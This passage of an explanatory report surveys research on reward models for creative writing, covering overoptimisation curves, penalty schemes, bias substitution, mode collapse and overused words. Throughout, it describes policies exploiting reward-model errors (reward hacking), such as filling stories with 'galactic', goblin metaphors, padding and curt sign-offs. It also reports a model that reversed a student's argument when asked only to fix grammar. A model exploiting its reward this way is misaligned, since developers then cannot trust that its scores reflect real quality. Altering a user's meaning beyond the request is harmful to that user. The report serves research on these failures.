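The screenwriters' judgements are closer to those that skilled readers might make, and standard reward models did badly on them. Li and colleagues trained models of three sizes. The standard versions scored between 51.8% and 54.1%, and the generative versions between 64.5% and 68.3%. They first trained the generative versions to imitate analyses by a stronger language model, then rewarded them for each correct verdict. The second stage added about 5 or 6 points.

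In LitBench, by contrast, written reasoning lowered accuracy. A standard reward model and a model that only named the winner both reached 78%, while one that wrote out its reasoning first reached 72%. That model was trained only to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations, not on its own verdicts, which may partly explain its lower score. LitBench also had nearly 44,000 training pairs labelled by readers, whereas Li and colleagues had about 4,000 labelled by screenwriters and used language models to label more. Written reasoning may help more when human judgements are scarce, but nobody has tested this directly.

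### When 60% accuracy is useful

A reward model that is right only 60% of the time can still improve a policy's writing if its errors are random, that is, if they don't consistently favour any feature of the text. Suppose skilled readers prefer stories that don't end by explaining a character's feelings. If the model is right about this in 60% of comparisons and its errors are independent, the majority of 101 comparisons will favour the better ending 98% of the time. Training uses many thousands of scores, so random errors largely cancel out.

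Another model could have the same accuracy and make the writing worse. Suppose that a fifth of the test pairs differ in whether the ending explains the feelings, and that the model always scores the explained ending higher. If it is right on 75% of the other pairs, its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 0% = 60%

Adding more comparisons doesn't help, because they all favour the wrong ending. The policy would learn to explain the feelings at the end of every story, even if the rest of its writing improved. A reward model with 90% accuracy could teach the same habit if its errors were concentrated on endings. A developer therefore can't judge from accuracy alone whether a reward model is safe to train against, and it helps to know what the pairs it gets wrong have in common.

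There is some evidence that imperfect reward models can be useful. Li and colleagues trained a policy against their generative reward model, which agreed with screenwriters 68% of the time. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the policy's stories to the starting model's in 72.4% of comparisons, and preferred the starting model's in 17.5%. They also preferred the policy's stories in 62.7% of comparisons with a policy trained the same way against the standard reward model. Enough of the generative reward model's errors must have cancelled out for the policy to improve, at least over this amount of training.

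But many of the known errors are systematic. Reward models have consistently favoured length, formatting, confident wording and the styles of particular language models. Scores below chance on large samples, as in WritingPreferenceBench and StoryAlign, also suggest systematic error, because random errors alone would leave a model at chance or above.

Some of the flaws that appear during training might also look like depth to a hurried reader. Baldo and colleagues add penalties when a policy's output shows recurring faults. In creative writing, one penalty is for characters who exchange dramatic lines that are circular or contradict each other. Another is for stories that build a whole society around something like toothpaste or bridge engineering as an allegory for a single emotional lesson.

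Removing one systematic error can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a small language model with RLHF. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty. The researchers argue that the model had switched from exploiting length to exploiting confident wording. Similarly, penalising overused metaphors might lead to overly solemn one-line paragraphs instead.

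Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of texts, including accuracy, can reliably distinguish a correction that removes a reward model's bias from one that only shifts it to another feature. The difference may appear only in what the policy writes after training, so they recommend checking that writing for several features at once and measuring its actual quality. None of the 30 published papers they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that its correction had worked.

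## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect score

A reward model that overrates sentimental endings does little harm if it only ranks a few ordinary drafts. It does much more harm in training, because the policy writes thousands of texts and becomes more likely to write the ones that score highest. This reinforces good texts, but also texts that score well only because of the reward model's errors.

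Best-of-n sampling is the simplest case. A model writes n texts for a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the text's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. A text that scores 4 points above average will then be about 2 points better than average, and error will account for the other 2.

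Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that with errors of this kind, stronger selection always improves the text, though quality rises less than the score does. Quality can fall if the errors grow as the texts become more unusual, which Gao and colleagues think is mainly what happens in practice. In their example, the reward model learns from texts in which longer answers are always better, so it also gives high scores to answers so long that the extra words no longer help.

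### The rise and fall of quality

Measuring this with human raters would take a great many judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in their place. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model, and found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

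Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement over the starting model. Roughly speaking, α sets how fast quality rises and β how fast the reward model's errors eat into the gain. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of drafts. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

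| Distance d | Drafts per prompt | True quality R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

In this example, the best-scoring of 22,000 drafts is no better than the best-scoring of six. The reward model's score keeps rising, so it can't be used to detect this. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula based on results from up to 1,000 drafts per prompt, then found it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

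For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The values of α and β differ between the two methods, and reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing.

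There is also some evidence from human raters. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising policies with KL penalties of different strengths and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually labellers were less likely to prefer summaries with higher scores.

Methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are the measure of quality. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

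Gao and colleagues' curves probably understate the problem for prose, because they measure only the difference between a small reward model and the labels it learned from. If the raters themselves favour length or a confident tone, a policy that exploits that preference will appear to improve.

### Two hundred steps of story writing

Baldo and colleagues tested this on fiction. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model against the LitBench reward model, which had been trained on Reddit users' votes on stories. At each of 200 steps, the Qwen model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, or about 100,000 in all. Training made a story more likely if it scored above the average for its prompt and less likely if below. A word that slightly raises a story's score gives that story an advantage over the other 15, so the word can spread quickly.

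As an independent check on quality, an LLM judge, GLM 5.2, graded 96 stories from each saved version of the policy on 22 criteria, using the EQ-Bench Creative Writing benchmark. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the judge's score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and had fallen to 54.8 by the end. Some of this fall may not be real, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck.

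The stories also converged on one theme. By the end of training, almost all of them contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A program can count the word, so this result can be measured without a judge, unlike the fall in the judge's score. The policy also developed habits in the reasoning it wrote before each story, although the reward model scored only the story. The prompts came from a Reddit forum, and the share of this reasoning that named the forum rose from 1% to 59%.

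Something similar has happened in released models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent goblin metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a playful personality called "Nerdy". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other outputs for the same problem. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions. During training, goblin mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward did not apply to those responses. A single goblin metaphor might be charming, so a rater who saw only one answer would have little reason to object to it.

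### Writing penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model but subtracts points for faults that appear during training. It works as follows:

1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts, with their scores and the current list of penalties.
2. It looks for faults in the stories that scored above average for their prompt. If it finds the same fault under at least two prompts, it writes a short description that a judge could apply to a single story.
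3. It checks the description against the existing penalties and discards it if one of them already covers the fault. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller language model checks every new story against the whole list. Each penalty that applies takes 0.5 points off the story's reward.
5. A penalty leaves the list once no story in a sample triggers it. GLM 5.2 can propose it again if the fault returns.

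The list gained 15 different penalties over the 200 steps. One was for stories that keep escalating until the fate of the world is at stake, as in a story about a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent. Others were for sceptics who change their minds after one short speech, stray foreign characters in the middle of sentences, and sentimental epilogues that repeat the story's theme. The results were:

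| Judge's score | Peak | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

The policy trained with penalties scored higher at the end than the other policy did at its best. Its score still fell slightly from its peak, so the penalties may have slowed overoptimisation rather than stopped it. Late in training, its reward-model score was lower than the other policy's (10.93 compared with 12.19), as we would expect if part of the other policy's score came from exploits.

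The main weakness of this result is that GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the stories. Part of the gain could come from the policy avoiding things that GLM 5.2 marks down, whether or not readers mind them. Some penalties are also a matter of taste. One applies to logs and official documents in the middle of a story, so a strict judge might penalize the ship's log in *Dracula*.

Baldo and colleagues checked for this problem in a parallel experiment on clinical counselling, where the policy wrote a counsellor's replies to a patient. Two other language models graded the same conversations, and their grades also indicated that the penalties helped. The researchers didn't repeat this check for the stories, and language models did the grading in both experiments, so it is still unclear how much better human readers would find the stories.

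### Repairing the reward model

A list of known exploits could also help developers correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this in the counselling experiment. The original reward model had learned from about 30,000 examples based on psychologists' judgements. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply triggered none of the penalties and the rejected reply triggered at least one. They trained a new reward model on the combined data, then trained a new policy against that model.

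The new reward model was 78.61% accurate on test pairs, up from 78.48%. The outside score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. Most of the exploits were new. Many of the original ones had made replies longer, for example by explaining the science behind a breathing exercise that the patient had already agreed to try. The new ones included curt sign-offs such as "Night." The new policy still asked several questions at once, one of the faults the extra pairs were supposed to correct.

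This result fits Lamparth and colleagues' finding that removing one bias can strengthen another, and is further evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor predictor of how well a reward model will work in training. It is weaker evidence against retraining in general, because the preferred replies had to score in roughly the top quarter according to the old reward model, so the new pairs may have carried over that model's undiscovered errors. The new pairs also contained no new human judgements.

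### The KL penalty and early stopping

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the starting model, but it doesn't distinguish improvements from exploits. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Quality levelled off sooner, but at any given distance from the starting model it was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic used a penalty so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary.

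In long texts, the penalty may even favour exploits over real improvements. Suppose the starting model uses "galactic" in one story in 1,000, and the trained policy uses it in every story but otherwise writes the same way. With β, the weight of the penalty, at 0.1, this habit costs

0.1 × ln 1,000 = 0.7 points per story

Now suppose the policy learns to choose the better word at 500 places in a story where the starting model chose it half the time. This costs

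0.1 × 500 × ln 2 = 35 points

The numbers are invented to illustrate a real difference. A verbal tic can spoil every story while barely changing the model's probabilities. Better style changes many small choices, and the penalty for those changes grows with the length of the text. A developer who sets β high enough to prevent the tic may therefore also prevent the improvement in style.

Early stopping means keeping the version of the policy from before quality began to fall. In the story experiment, stopping at the peak would have avoided the 4.1-point drop. But the developer needs an outside measure to find the peak, because the reward-model score keeps rising after it. If that measure came from human readers, one person would need about 18 hours to read a single version's 96 test stories at 2,000 words each. Stopping early also limits the gain, and it doesn't remove exploits that the policy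 has already learned.

To detect when a policy was exploiting errors in its reward model, Anthropic's researchers split their human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained the policy against only one. The two models' scores agreed at first and then diverged, with the model not used in training giving the lower scores. This comparison helps to detect exploits that work on only one of the models, but the researchers caution that both may make the same errors.

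How far training can safely go also depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rough rule for the largest achievable improvement:

improvement ∝ √min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Setting K far above log M risks overoptimisation without adding to the achievable gain. Because of the logarithm, extra data helps surprisingly little. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 would double the raters' reading but, by this rule, raise the achievable gain by only about 4%.

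Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. Improvement clearly grew much more slowly than the number of comparisons or its square root. But for their smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as √log M, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for this exact formula. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences.

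### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. With five models whose errors are independent and equally large, the typical error of the average is 1/√5, or about 45%, of a single model's. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this with a gold reward model in place of people, and averaging helped little. The good results came from more conservative rules, such as using the lowest of the models' scores or lowering a text's score when the models' scores for it differed.

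Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles with human comparisons and reached a more cautious conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But given the same 16 texts, two reward models that started from different language models ranked different texts first more than half the time.

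For Reddit summaries, a larger reward model compared the text that each method chose from a set of drafts with the starting model's output. A single reward model's choices won 85.3% of comparisons on average. Those of an ensemble of five reward models built on the same language model won 87.3%, and those of an ensemble built on five different language models won 90%.

In reinforcement learning, the more varied ensembles also overoptimised less often, but they could not correct errors that all their members shared. When the researchers trained a chat assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers with lists rose to about 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. Summaries became twice as long. In a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because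 a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models trained on the same data can give similar but wrong scores to texts unlike any in that data. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore a poor guide to quality when the policy's writing is least like that data. An ensemble might prevent a quirk like "galactic" if only one reward model scores the word highly, but it would do much less to prevent long-windedness or any other fault that every member has learned to reward from raters' choices.

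### Fresh human labels

Human raters can also judge the policy's new outputs during training. Anthropic's researchers repeatedly collected comparisons of their latest policy's answers, added these to the earlier data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They thought their reward models had become unreliable at high scores because the original data contained few high-scoring answers, and an improved policy produces more of them. But the new comparisons are harder to learn from. The final reward model correctly predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on the original data and 67% of the time on answers from the improved policies.

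Gao and colleagues' curve gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the final quality rises by

β × d × log k

This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together. With invented values of β = 0.25 and d = 4, two rounds add 0.69, four add 1.39 and eight add 2.08, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds another 0.69.

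In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on small models, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods improved little after the third round. The best results came from keeping all the earlier comparisons and restarting each round from the original model. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, so a developer who discovers an exploit late may have to discard the policy as well as the reward model.

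*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also found, mostly with simulated raters, that updating the reward model during training worked better than only tuning the KL penalty. Human raters would have to read new long texts in every round. Unlike simulated raters, they can get tired or skim, and they could correct only the faults they noticed.

Some faults are also invisible in a single comparison. Once every story contains "galactic", both stories in a pair contain it, so the rater's choice can't penalize the word. Someone who read thirty of the stories in a row would notice it. Anthropic's researchers partly addressed the loss of variety by collecting answers from several stages of training at once. With stories, this would let raters compare one from late in training that contains the word with an earlier one that doesn't.

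## Why preference-trained prose becomes uniform and hard to steer

A policy can fill its stories with "galactic" because the reward model overrates the word. But preference training can make prose more uniform even when the reward model predicts raters' choices perfectly. One reason is how the training objective turns scores into probabilities. Another is typicality bias, which means that raters tend to prefer text that sounds familiar.

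Researchers call the loss of variety mode collapse because the output narrows to its most probable forms, or modes. Gwern's essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes strange examples, such as models refusing to write unrhymed poetry.

### Small gaps in score

Written out as a formula, the best policy under a KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the training objective. For any policy π, it equals

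β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

For two texts A and B, the constant cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

The gap in score is divided by β, which is usually small, and then goes into an exponent. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the results are:

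| Gap in score | Raters choose A | Best policy writes A, β = 0.1 | Best policy writes A, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 62% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 88% | 99.995% |

In the second row, raters can hardly tell the texts apart, and the reward model's scores correctly reflect this. Yet at β = 0.02, the best policy writes B only about once in 150 times. This happens whether raters have divided tastes or all find A very slightly better. These figures are limits rather than forecasts, because real training usually stops short of the best policy.

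### A preference for the familiar

If two texts have exactly the same score, the formula leaves their original proportions unchanged. Typicality bias removes this protection, because equally good texts no longer get equal scores. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, connect the bias to findings in psychology, for example that people come to like things they have met often and tend to believe statements that are easy to read. Leaving out a noise term, they model the reward as

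r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the text's real quality, the logarithm measures how probable the starting model finds the text, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two phrasings are equally good, and the starting model uses the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, then γ is 5. Raising the probabilities to the fifth power gives 0.078 and 0.010, or about 88% and 12% after rescaling them to sum to 1. In an essay with 20 places where either phrasing would work, the first would appear about 18 times instead of 12.

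To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of chat answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more probable answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using probabilities from GLM 4.5, each ±0.07. Both were base models, trained only to predict text.

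This is good evidence that raters favor probable text, but this preference may be partly justified, because the more probable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer.

The size of the effect on long prose is also uncertain. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a 200-token answer, 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of about 0.003 in the formula. At β = 0.1, that would raise γ to only 1.03, far below the 5 in the example.

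### How much variety models lose

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kirk and colleagues (2023) found RLHF significantly reduced the variety of a model's output compared with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

Zhang and colleagues measured how diversity fell across the stages of training. They used Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version from each stage, and had the 70-billion-parameter versions continue poems. They converted each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity between embeddings. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Supervised fine-tuning removed more diversity than preference training, which nearly halved what was left.

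*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some model families lose most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in preference training. Some models produce more varied output than the human data they are supposed to match.

Different companies' models also resemble one another. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

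Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request are bound to look similar. They found that even pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

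The frequency of the river metaphor is harder to explain away. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of those they re-examined from the original study. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would do so if given the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying crowd workers, but dropped the attempt because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

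### Overused words

Counting words makes it easier to compare models with people. Paech and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, write 2,000 pieces of fiction, and compared its word frequencies with those in human writing. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in the model's fiction as in the human writing. The ratio is so high partly because the name is rare in human text, but common words also recurred in set combinations. With minor words removed, "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent and "voice trembling slightly" 731 times. Some models used sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people did.

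These counts don't show which stage of training is responsible. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares two versions of Llama 3.2, one from before instruction and preference training and one from after. Each version continued 9,853 medical abstracts from their halfway points. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version did, and all but one of these were also significantly more common in its text than in the real abstracts.

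Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts, similar in length and content, with many more of the overused words in one version than in the other. Since AI developers often recruit raters in the Global South, they hired people from countries there, mostly in Africa, where English is widely used. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the version with more of the words.

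By the formula above, this preference would multiply the odds of the wordier version by 2.6 at β = 0.1 and by about 120 at β = 0.02. So a preference too weak for any rater to notice could have an obvious effect.

But the preference is not well established. The researchers' main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but tested its estimate against zero instead of 50%. The estimate's 95% interval, about 49.3% to 55.5%, includes an even split. Participants also chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most.

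Some verbal habits come from the examples that models imitate. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing stories about lighthouses and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used to train it after its initial training on general text. Changing the raters would not remove such a habit, though preference training might strengthen it.

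### Eyeball kicks

Word counts measure only part of what readers complain about. In "Hydrogen Jukeboxes", the blogger nostalgebraist analyses fiction by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He borrows Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a showy phrase that impresses the reader at once. In one of R1's stories, a woman finds her shadow under the kitchen table, coiled "like a serpent made of smoke". In another, a jar of laughter breaks and the laughter pools on the floor.

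Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, also listed the habits behind such phrases. The models reused a small set of images, such as echoes, whispers and rivers, and repeatedly paired something abstract with something physical. When asked for a new version of a story, they mostly rearranged the same effects.

Scott Alexander discussed the essay in May 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He suggested that R1 and an experimental OpenAI fiction model wrote this way because they were small, were under strong pressure to please, and learned from raters with minimal training. Such a model learns easy tricks that impress inexperienced readers. One eyeball kick can work well, but one every three sentences becomes tiresome.

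Alexander compares this with an account by a Kenyan writer whose English people mistake for ChatGPT's. In the writer's school exams, pupils had forty minutes to impress a marker, so they learned to open with a proverb and to write "strode purposefully" instead of "walked".

The imitation experiment gives some support to the part of this explanation about raters, since readers without literary training favoured passages from ordinary models. Juzek and Ward also suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality.

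The claim about size is weaker. R1 has 671 billion parameters, although it uses only 37 billion for each token, and the newer models Schaeffer and colleagues tested still used the river. Alexander only infers that R1's style came from RLHF. Its developers also relied heavily on verifiable rewards, so human ratings may not be the main cause.

Typicality bias doesn't explain eyeball kicks very well either, because it predicts conventional prose, and an image like laughter pooling on a floor is unfamiliar to most readers. Such images might still be typical of what a model has learned to associate with literary writing. If they aren't, the more likely explanation is that raters enjoyed the surprise and training made such images routine.

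Eliot, a developer who trained a literary model called waffler-1 on a small budget, blames AI companies' priorities, which don't include optimising creative writing. Eliot says waffler-1 writes significantly more interesting poetry and prose than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but doesn't plan to release the model, so other readers can't check the claim.

### When instructions fail

A user who dislikes a model's default style can ask for a different one, or ask the model to leave their own writing mostly alone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested the second request on 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students had written them in 2021, before ChatGPT, then revised them after expert feedback. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. In some prompts they asked for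 a general revision, and in others for only minimal edits or grammatical corrections.

The models' revisions moved the essays' embeddings further than the students' own revisions did, and in a shared direction rather than various ones, even when the models were asked only to correct grammar. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America is not ready for them. When correcting the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's premise, and dropped the word "perhaps".

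When asked for minimal edits, the models also increased the number of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. The students' own revisions typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%.

The prompts may have made this test too hard. The expert feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so a model given it and asked to correct only grammar had conflicting instructions. But Abdulhai and colleagues found a larger shift in emotional language without the feedback, which suggests the feedback doesn't explain the whole effect.

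They also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than essays by people without access. People who used it lightly wrote essays much like those of people without access. The heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people without access, so satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the loss. The heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people they were.

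Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that RLHF rewards text that most people find convincing, but they didn't compare models before and after RLHF. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give more direct evidence that this kind of training makes models harder to steer. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, for example one favouring personal choice and one favouring the group. They trained models to prefer one side, then tested them on new questions.

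The trained side came to dominate the models' default answers. The models also became worse at giving the other side when told to, especially with a weaker KL penalty. In most of the failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the instruction. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability while mostly leaving the default answers unchanged.

The experiment was about values and used deliberately one-sided training data, so it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has the same effect on prose. But it suggests why asking for a plain style might fail. If training has always favoured ornate prose, the model may have become worse at telling which of two sentences is plainer.

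Changing the sampling settings may not help either. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, that option's lead exceeded 14 on a logarithmic scale, or odds of about 1.2 million to 1. Raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to appear, but doubling it from 1 to 2 would only reduce a lead of 14 to 7, which is still odds of about 1,100 to 1.

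### Getting variety back

Zhang and colleagues get more varied responses by asking a model for five responses and an estimated probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. They argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. It therefore repeats one particular joke when asked for a joke, but gives a varied set when asked for a range of jokes with probabilities, because a varied set is the most typical response to that request.

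One test of verbalized sampling used the story opening "Without a goodbye". With an ordinary prompt, three example stories all began with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one was about an email from a childhood friend, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses while the music is playing. On the poem task, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 23.8% for an ordinary prompt.

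People noticed the difference as well. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of outputs as follows:

| | Ordinary prompt | Plain request for a list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did no better than a plain request for many answers, at least when the answers were short. In an LLM judge's ratings, producing several responses lowered quality little or not at all for larger models and somewhat for smaller ones. Neither study tested texts of several thousand words. A user could ask for five plans or openings and have the model develop one, but it might well return to its usual style as it wrote the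 rest.

Schaeffer and colleagues got more variety by rewording the request for a metaphor. One prompt described the model as a poet known for startling images, and another told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share that used the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers with no identifiable idea also roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of the new variety may therefore be only in the wording.

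Telling a model to avoid a list of words has limited effect and can backfire, so Paech and colleagues suppress overused phrases while the model writes. When a listed phrase appears, their program goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and has the model continue from there. This removed all the listed phrases without lowering an LLM judge's ratings, but it cut writing speed by 69% to 96%.

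They also trained the model to avoid these phrases by adjusting only the token where each phrase would begin. This removed 83% to 92% of the phrases and kept the ratings within 1% of the original. An ordinary preference-training method removed 80% to 82% when given the same pairs, and lowered the ratings by 6 to 15 points. However, a list of phrases can't cover every eyeball kick, because the images change even when the trick is the same.

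Further training on good prose can change the style itself. In the imitation experiment, further training on particular authors' books did this, though only in short passages.

Developers could also change the objective that causes the narrowing. Dierking and colleagues' method lets the developer specify how often each perspective should appear in a model's answers, then maximises the reward while keeping the answers close to those proportions. In theory, this changes how often each perspective appears but not how the best policy chooses among answers within each one. For fiction, a developer might specify that a third of stories should end without resolving the conflict. An LLM judge would have to recognise such endings reliably, and qualities like rhythm or voice would be harder to recognise.

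## How training for code and mathematics affects prose

Preference training explains some of what readers dislike in models' prose, such as its uniformity. Readers also complain that recent models are hard to follow, which may instead be due to too little human feedback. Verifiable rewards depend on whether an answer is right, regardless of whether anyone can understand it.

Suppose a model fixes a bug and tells the programmer, "The report crashed when a date was blank, so I made it skip blank dates." It could also have written, "Null-date guard added, crash path closed." If only unit tests on the code determine the reward, it is the same for both messages. A human rater would probably prefer the first, but no rater reads either. The wording can therefore change during training, and any pressure to be brief will favour the second message.

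This can't explain the whole gap. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote stories that failed most of the experts' tests in *Art or Artifice?* in 2023, before verifiable rewards became standard. But it might explain why newer models' prose is often dense, which Clark, Martin and Mahowald investigated in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*

### Seven signs of difficult text

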